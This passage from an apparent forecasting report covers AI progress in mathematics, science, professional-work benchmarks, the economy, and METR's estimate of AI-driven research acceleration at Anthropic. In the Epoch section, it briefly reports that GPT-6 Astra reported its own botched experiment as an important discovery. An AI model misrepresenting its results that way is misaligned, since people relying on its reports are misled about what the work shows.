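A computer can check a Lean proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts without anyone having to read the failures. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of its roughly 4,000 problems, and its more than 3,600 failures used only computing time. With the same success rate, a laboratory that could test ten ideas a year would make slightly less than one discovery a year, however quickly AI supplied the ideas.

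Automatic checking also lets developers train a model on its own successful attempts. They can't do this with a proposed chemical reaction until somebody has run it.

Even in mathematics, a computer can check only part of the work, and AI did worse on the rest. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof of the September result doesn't match the written proof published with it. The Lean proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Nobody could yet explain in ordinary terms why the Riemann proof works.

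Explanations matter because mathematicians often value a famous problem mainly for the ideas that come from working on it. Five days before OpenAI's September announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He also wrote that an answer would not radically change weather prediction or climate modeling, since engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do. Kovac likewise expects any practical use to be years away, if one ever comes (*What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*). Counting solved problems therefore overstates how much AI has sped up mathematics, at least until people understand the new proofs.

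### Biology, chemistry and medicine

Computers can score the answers to some questions in experimental science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a public database of shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring. Most questions in biology have no such database, so the answer has to come from a new experiment.

Faster reasoning can shorten only part of that process. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with four to find and test it in the laboratory and six for trials in patients. If AI makes the laboratory stage ten times as fast, the drug still takes 6.4 years, so the whole process is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the laboratory stage took no time, the drug would take six years. Large gains would require shorter trials, fewer failed trials or running several at once, which depend on regulators, money and how quickly patients respond, as well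 as on AI.

A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 gives an idea of how scientists use AI, but it doesn't measure discoveries. It covers a program that gives researchers extra access to ChatGPT, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* summarizes its three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 250 researchers, imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI | 97.6% expected it sooner, 72% by at least three years and 21.6% by seven years or more |
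| Estimates of time saved | The survey's participants, averaged over eight kinds of work | The same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI |
| Records of use | 580,186 scientific messages from 1,819 researchers, August 20 to September 22 | 27.7% for reading and learning, 26.9% for writing and communication, 0.4% for research done by AI from start to finish |

The widely quoted 97.6% is a forecast, and it includes people who expect only a small gain. The 72% figure is more informative. Saving three years out of ten means progress about 1.4 times as fast, in line with the drug example, where AI saves 3.6 years by speeding up the laboratory stage alone. Saving seven years means progress more than three times as fast. For the drug, that would require halving the length of the trials even if the laboratory work took no time.

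A factor of 1.9 would mean that the same work takes 47% less time with AI, but the figure is based on researchers' own estimates. These researchers had applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then agreed to a survey about AI, so they probably find AI more useful than most scientists do. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial. A better study would give AI to randomly chosen laboratories and compare how many confirmed results the laboratories with and without it produced.

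In the message records, the most objective part of the study, scientists used ChatGPT mainly to read and write, and hardly ever to run a whole project. Asked what limited their research, 51.8% of participants named time or staffing, 43.8% funding and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. AI can relieve a shortage of staff, but the other two limits mostly concern money and experiments.

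### Does success in mathematics carry over?

The case for moving dates earlier is that AI produced original results sooner than almost anyone expected. Todd had given such a breakthrough only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because of the large gap he expected between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Within weeks of AI's near-perfect score on FrontierMath, OpenAI released hundreds of results on previously unsolved problems. Forecasts that research ability would arrive late because models could not have new ideas have lost much of their basis.

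People still did a good deal of the original thinking behind the most famous results. Alpöge steered the Riemann search for months, and the Yang–Mills and September Navier–Stokes proofs extended methods mathematicians had developed earlier. The October results are better evidence that AI can work alone, since most of them needed only one prompt. AI also contributed ideas to less publicized work. *Mass gap for finite connections in supercritical percolation* (2026), a paper on random networks, credits GPT with a conceptually valuable part of one difficult step, although its human authors directed the overall proof and used AI mostly to check and polish it.

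The counterargument is that mathematics is unusually favorable to AI. A system may excel where a computer can score its work but be poor at judging whether an experiment was well designed or a question is worth asking. The autumn results give this argument some support, since AI got the steps that Lean could check right but was weaker at stating the right theorem, crediting earlier work and explaining the proof. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics could soon be "solved", as many people think chess has been. Unlike chess players, who all pursue the same fixed goal, mathematicians also decide which questions to study.

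That argument is weaker if the same reasoning ability helps with both mathematics and laboratory science, and the only difference is that feedback is slower in the laboratory. A model that can construct a long proof can probably also find a flaw in a biologist's statistics or suggest a better experiment. AI would then speed up laboratory science too, but by less, because testing each suggestion would take time.

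Forecasters should therefore move their dates by different amounts for different kinds of research. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has already passed milestones that most forecasts put decades away. Fields where researchers can test ideas by simulation come next, and their dates should also move earlier, though simulations can be wrong in ways that Lean proofs cannot. In medicine, AI may find promising treatments much sooner, but when patients receive them still depends mostly on trials.

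## 2025 and 2026: skilled paid work, and why employment lags behind capability

Very few skilled people prove theorems for a living, so several organisations test AI agents on other professional work. They give the agents the kind of assignment that clients and employers give people, then compare the results with a professional's to see how close AI is to doing the work. Scores on these tests rose quickly in 2026. The economy has changed much less, and economists expect AI to have only modest effects on it by 2030.

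### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete an entire freelance project. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them for samples of their past work. They rejected more than half of the samples and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The final test has 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost about $600, though half cost $200 or less.

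An AI agent gets the client's instructions and any files that came with them. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. In the first tests the judges agreed 94% of the time, but nearly all the AI work was bad, which made agreement easy. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

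| Model | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In 13 months the best result rose from six projects out of 240 to about 99, or 41%. With 240 projects, chance would rarely move that score by more than about six percentage points, so it can't explain the increase.

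Better test conditions explain some of the rise in scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized their work until it approved the result. But the models also improved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements to the test, and Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1.

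The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold over those 13 months. Another rise of that size would take the score to 95% by the end of 2027. That date is probably too early, because the testers can make the improvement from one hour to 24 only once.

The failures in October 2025 were often crude. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

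By mid-2026 the mistakes were harder to spot. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

The Center for AI Safety also tuned an AI agent to match human judges on older models, then had it grade newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Good grading requires opening the files in professional software and examining them as a client would, which AI agents do badly. An employer who hands work to AI therefore still needs people to check it.

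AI succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took freelancers longer, whereas its success rate on METR's software tasks falls as the tasks get longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that took people hours, but it couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving game, which skilled people do quickly. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons to a month or a year of work may therefore be useful for programming but much less so for a designer's job.

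The budget for these tests gives a rough idea of when AI becomes worth using. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client always tries AI first, spends the full $150, and hires a freelancer for $600 whenever AI fails. At a 15.8% success rate, the client saves an average of $95 in freelancers' fees per project, less than the AI costs. At 41.3%, the client saves $248, which is $98 more than the AI costs. This assumes that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and it leaves out the cost of checking the work. Even at the higher success rate, a client who spends more than $98 per project on checking would do better to hire the freelancer from the start.

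Even a perfect score would leave much remote work untested. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or talking with the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

### Office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, all from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. One task is to prepare a customer quote for a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to answer a question about a government savings plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take people an average of about seven hours each.

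Professionals compare the AI's work with that of a human expert in the same field, without knowing which is which. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reports that graders rated its work at least as good as the expert's on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

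Brand and Burnham compare the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by professionals | Written by professionals and made harder for AI |
| Typical result | Pictures, video, audio or 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer |
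| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Depending on the test, a journalist could have reported that month that AI matched professionals on most of their work or on almost none of it. AI handled text much better than images and sound, which explains much of the gap between the first two tests. It did worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though its tasks were shorter, probably because it had to find the right documents in a cluttered folder and because the tasks were chosen to be hard.

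GDPval also makes some work easier than it would be in an office. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that is now over, so an AI with web access can look up what happened. In every task, somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the information. Brand and Burnham conclude that even an AI with very high scores on all three tests would change how people work more than it would replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

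Newer models have not always done better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models with each other instead of with people. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

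### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Tests written for many companies can't include much of what an employee knows about one company. Epoch AI therefore tested AI on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Earlier, in February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to get AI to do his own tasks. It failed all of them, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

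In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October by the standards they apply to employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time.

AI did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. It was worse at tasks that involve judgment or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

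In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new set of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects, because a freelancer with clear instructions can succeed without knowing the client's business, while an employee has to understand what colleagues want without a full explanation.

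AI's work can also improve for a long time before it becomes usable. Suppose a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. If its success rate on each requirement rises to 99%, it will complete the whole task about 90% of the time. A fairly small improvement on each requirement can therefore turn a tool that needs constant correction into one that an employer can mostly leave alone.

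Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI staff dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work.

### Little effect on the economy so far

AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet, as Todd found, largely because people used it for only 5.7% of their work at the end of 2025. If people produced 25% more in the hours when they used AI, total output per hour would rise by only 1.4%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, the total gain would be 5.7%.

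AI should first affect employment among young people in occupations where it can do much of the work, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do, and followed employment by age. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

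The pattern fits what would happen if AI replaced beginners' routine work but not experienced workers' judgment, though other causes could also produce it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so a firm that cut all its staff equally would not affect the result. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior staff for other jobs, regardless of AI. The decline also began when few companies were making serious use of AI, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of it.

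*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys on chatbot use with official records for about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found no significant change in pay or hours worked, though users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. Denmark's experience may differ from America's, and a study that follows people already in work can easily miss beginners who never got hired.

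Both studies cover a period before AI could complete many whole projects. They are reasonable evidence that chatbots caused no mass unemployment, but they can't show how the agents of late 2026 will affect employment.

### Ten times the output, with the job still there

A job usually consists of many tasks, and the ones that AI can't do limit how much it helps. An insurance investigator might need 40 hours to complete a case. If AI learns to do 90% of the work instantly, such as reading the files, checking the figures and drafting the report, the investigator still has to spend four hours interviewing people and deciding what to believe. The investigator can then complete ten cases in a 40-hour week instead of one. Making the AI better at the tasks it already does can't raise that number higher.

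If AI does a share *a* of the work in no time, and the worker spends the time saved on more of the remaining tasks, then

greatest possible output = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

times the original. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. At 100%, the worker's time no longer limits output, and the employer doesn't need the worker at all. The last few percent therefore matter far more to the job than to a benchmark score.

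In practice the gain is smaller because somebody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, the investigator spends nine hours checking and four on the rest, so each case takes 13 hours and output rises only about threefold.

The number of people employed also depends on how much more of the work customers want. If each investigator can handle ten times as many cases and customers order ten times as many, nobody loses a job. If lower prices lead customers to order only three times as many, only three of every ten investigators are still needed, and the rest have to find other work.

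The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to master only 90% of the useful tasks in each office occupation, so AGI could arrive while every one of those occupations still needs people for a tenth of its tasks. Full automation of labor, which AI researchers expect much later, requires AI to do that tenth as well.

Several things can delay adoption even after AI can do a task:

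- **Reorganisation.** If AI drafts ten times as many reports, the company gains little until its managers can review ten times as many. It may have to change who approves what, retrain staff and move records out of old systems.
- **Reliability.** An assistant that makes a serious mistake once in 50 attempts is useful for finding ideas but dangerous for issuing payments, unless checking is cheap.
- **Liability and law.** A building owner wants a firm to sue if the roof fails, and many places require a licensed engineer to approve the plans. AI can do the calculations without changing who must sign.
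- **Price.** Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. They expect the best models to matter mainly in a few fields, such as chip design, finance and software, and criticize GDPval for choosing its occupations by industries' share of GDP.

### Would whole-job AI spread faster?

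In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these delays will make AI's effects on the economy arrive over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect a large effect eventually.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing useful products and from adopting them. Each has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a much better model every few months, but a hospital can't replace its procedures that often. Electricity followed the same pattern. Factory owners at first just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged whole factories around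 electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and people spend more and more of their working time directing and supervising it. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Their essay clearly implies a low chance of transformative AI by 2030, but it can't be converted into a specific figure.

The main reply is that past technologies spread slowly because each did only part of a job. Electric motors, for example, couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An AI that could do everything an office worker does could take over the worker's email account, instructions and deadlines, so the company would hardly need to reorganise, and the AI could plan any reorganisation it did need. New companies could start with AI workers and compete with older ones from the first day.

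Mazeika and colleagues add that displaced workers might have no other jobs to move into. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn work that calculators couldn't do. An AI with the general abilities needed for all of today's remote work could probably learn the new jobs too.

The reply is strong for work that people do entirely on a computer and that no law reserves for humans. It is weaker for medicine, construction and government, where customers, courts and regulators would still have to accept the change. Companies would also need enough chips to run the AI workers they wanted, at a cost per worker below a human salary.

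Evidence up to late 2026 can't settle this dispute. The share of work done with AI's help grew by only about 40% in 2025, which fits the gradual spread that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But no AI could do a whole professional job that year, so the figures don't test how quickly such an AI would spread. Epoch AI's experience with charts slightly favors the reply, since its staff began to automate the task as soon as AI could usually do it properly, but that was one simple task in a small organisation that studies AI. If both sides are right about the cases they have in mind, adoption will be slow while AI does most of a job and much faster once it can do all of it.

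### What economists expect by 2030

Economists mostly expect AI to spread gradually. In the survey by Karger and others, economists' median forecast for annual US growth was only half a percentage point above the usual projections, even though they thought moderate or rapid AI progress was likely.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the share of work done with AI to rise from 5.7% to 18% over the five years to 2030. If people produce 25% more in the hours when they use AI, that rise would add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. If AI doubles what they produce in those hours, it would add 2.2 points a year. The economists' median therefore looks reasonable if AI remains a moderately useful assistant, but too low if it becomes a very good one.

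The best-known cautious estimate, from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is lower still. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14%, total productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. The 4.6% is weighted by economic value and counts only profitable uses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.7% of work that people already did with AI's help by the end of 2025. Still, AI is being used much more widely and improving much faster than Acemoglu assumed.

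All these calculations multiply the amount of work AI affects by how much AI helps with it. They would fail if AI began to do whole jobs on its own. Output would then depend on how many AI workers companies could afford to run, and a forecast based on the hours people spend using AI would miss most of the growth.

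## 2025 and 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies also employ skilled people, whose work produces better AI. If AI speeds up that work, as in Davidson's 2023 model, forecasts that extend past trends in computing power, time horizons or benchmark scores will give dates that are too late, because human researchers did most of the work behind those trends.

Forecasters need to know both how large a speed-up is and what caused it. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace of progress. If AI has doubled the pace and it stays doubled, the wait is two years. If the pace doubles again after each stretch of progress that used to take a year, the four stretches take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about eleven months total. But if the first doubling came from a burst of spending that a company can't repeat, the wait could go back to nearly four years.

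### Programmers with and without AI

In the first careful trial, AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) puts the slowdown at 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. That error of roughly 40 percentage points is the main reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

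The trial is weak evidence about AI companies in 2026 because the developers knew their code very well, some had little practice with AI, and they used tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

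When METR published these results in February 2026, it called them unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and could no longer say how long a task had taken.

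Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. The total saving is 26%, but if the developer leaves those two out, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably lower bounds. This problem grows as the tools improve, so these randomized trials are becoming harder to run just when they would be most useful.

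### Three times the speed, twice the value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful work the person produced with it). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but adds little value if the project didn't need the chart.

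The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. Median answers to three differently worded questions about the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The value figures are closer to what a forecaster needs, but even they are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

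### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions, and their answers have risen quickly. In an early set of answers from heavy users of AI, the median was a twofold gain, according to a comment quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. By March 2026 the median in a staff survey was fourfold. The early samples included fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

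Records of the code that staff add to the company's software don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies about uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that

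research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The uplift depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved nearly all their time into coding, and AI needs to have made coding only about four times as fast to explain the eightfold rise. The uplift is then about 3.1. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time out of coding, and AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast. The uplift is then about 2.75.

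Counting lines of code is the weak point of this estimate. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives an uplift of about two. Researchers may also produce a lot of code they barely need, because it takes little effort or because they enjoy it.

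Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the rise. In late 2025, AI probably already wrote most of the code and output was 2.5 times the old level, yet output more than tripled over the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that it helped more with engineering than with research judgment. Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement because more productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

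### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

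The findings appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Pace on a benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9 |
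| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A guess that METR calls substantially uncertain |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, so it made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test items is distributed, and most of these fit the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore consistent with almost no acceleration. Most of the METR team settled on about two because of other evidence that they couldn't publish.

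Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made it hard to maintain that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and then kept rising at the old pace, as one could argue from public models alone. But a jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well.

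METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation suggests an acceleration nearer 1.4, and the second fits better with 1.9.

On the cause of the acceleration, METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training computation faster. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

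Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding may matter more to forecasts than how much AI speeds up research now, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the withheld details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

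So the public can check the 1.9 at least in part, but has to take the 80% on trust. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking. Anthropic's interests are less clear. The company was about to offer shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also asking the whole industry to slow down.

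### Just under two, or just over

METR published a second document on the same day, about what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's risk report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that staff merged, and that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less firm, with a central estimate that Brinsa puts at just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

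METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the policy AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already meets it. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether a company has passed the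 threshold, because the interval includes values below and above two.

### From uplift to acceleration

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if it were accurate, models could still be improving only twice as fast.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and one simple way to represent this is

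research output = labor^0.4 × experimental computation^0.6

The exponents are illustrative, since nobody has measured them well. With these values, doubling labor alone raises output by 32%, and doubling both inputs doubles output.

By METR's figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If experimental computation has only kept to its old trend, the formula gives a labor uplift of 1.7^(1/0.4), or about 3.8. The first row of the table uses the formula's exponents, and the others use the weights that Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have suggested for labor.

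| Exponent on labor | Uplift needed for progress 1.7 times as fast | Uplift needed for twice as fast | Acceleration if uplift is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 times |

With any of these weights, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 implies progress 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in the spring that its pace had not doubled. A true uplift of 12 would imply more acceleration than METR found. Either the staff overestimate their gains, which is likely, or the formula leaves something out.

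Cotra thinks it leaves out two things. First, capabilities also grow because companies train models on more chips, and AI help for researchers doesn't speed up that part. If better methods and bigger training runs each used to contribute half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. With an exponent of 0.5, that requires a labor uplift of nine. Second, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the uplift at Anthropic at about 10, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

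An uplift of 10 is a bigger gain than having ten times as many staff, because ten people working side by side duplicate effort and have to coordinate, so they rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day outside and doing everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. Anyone who finds that hard to believe of Anthropic in October 2026 has a reason to look for other causes of the acceleration.

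### More chips for experiments

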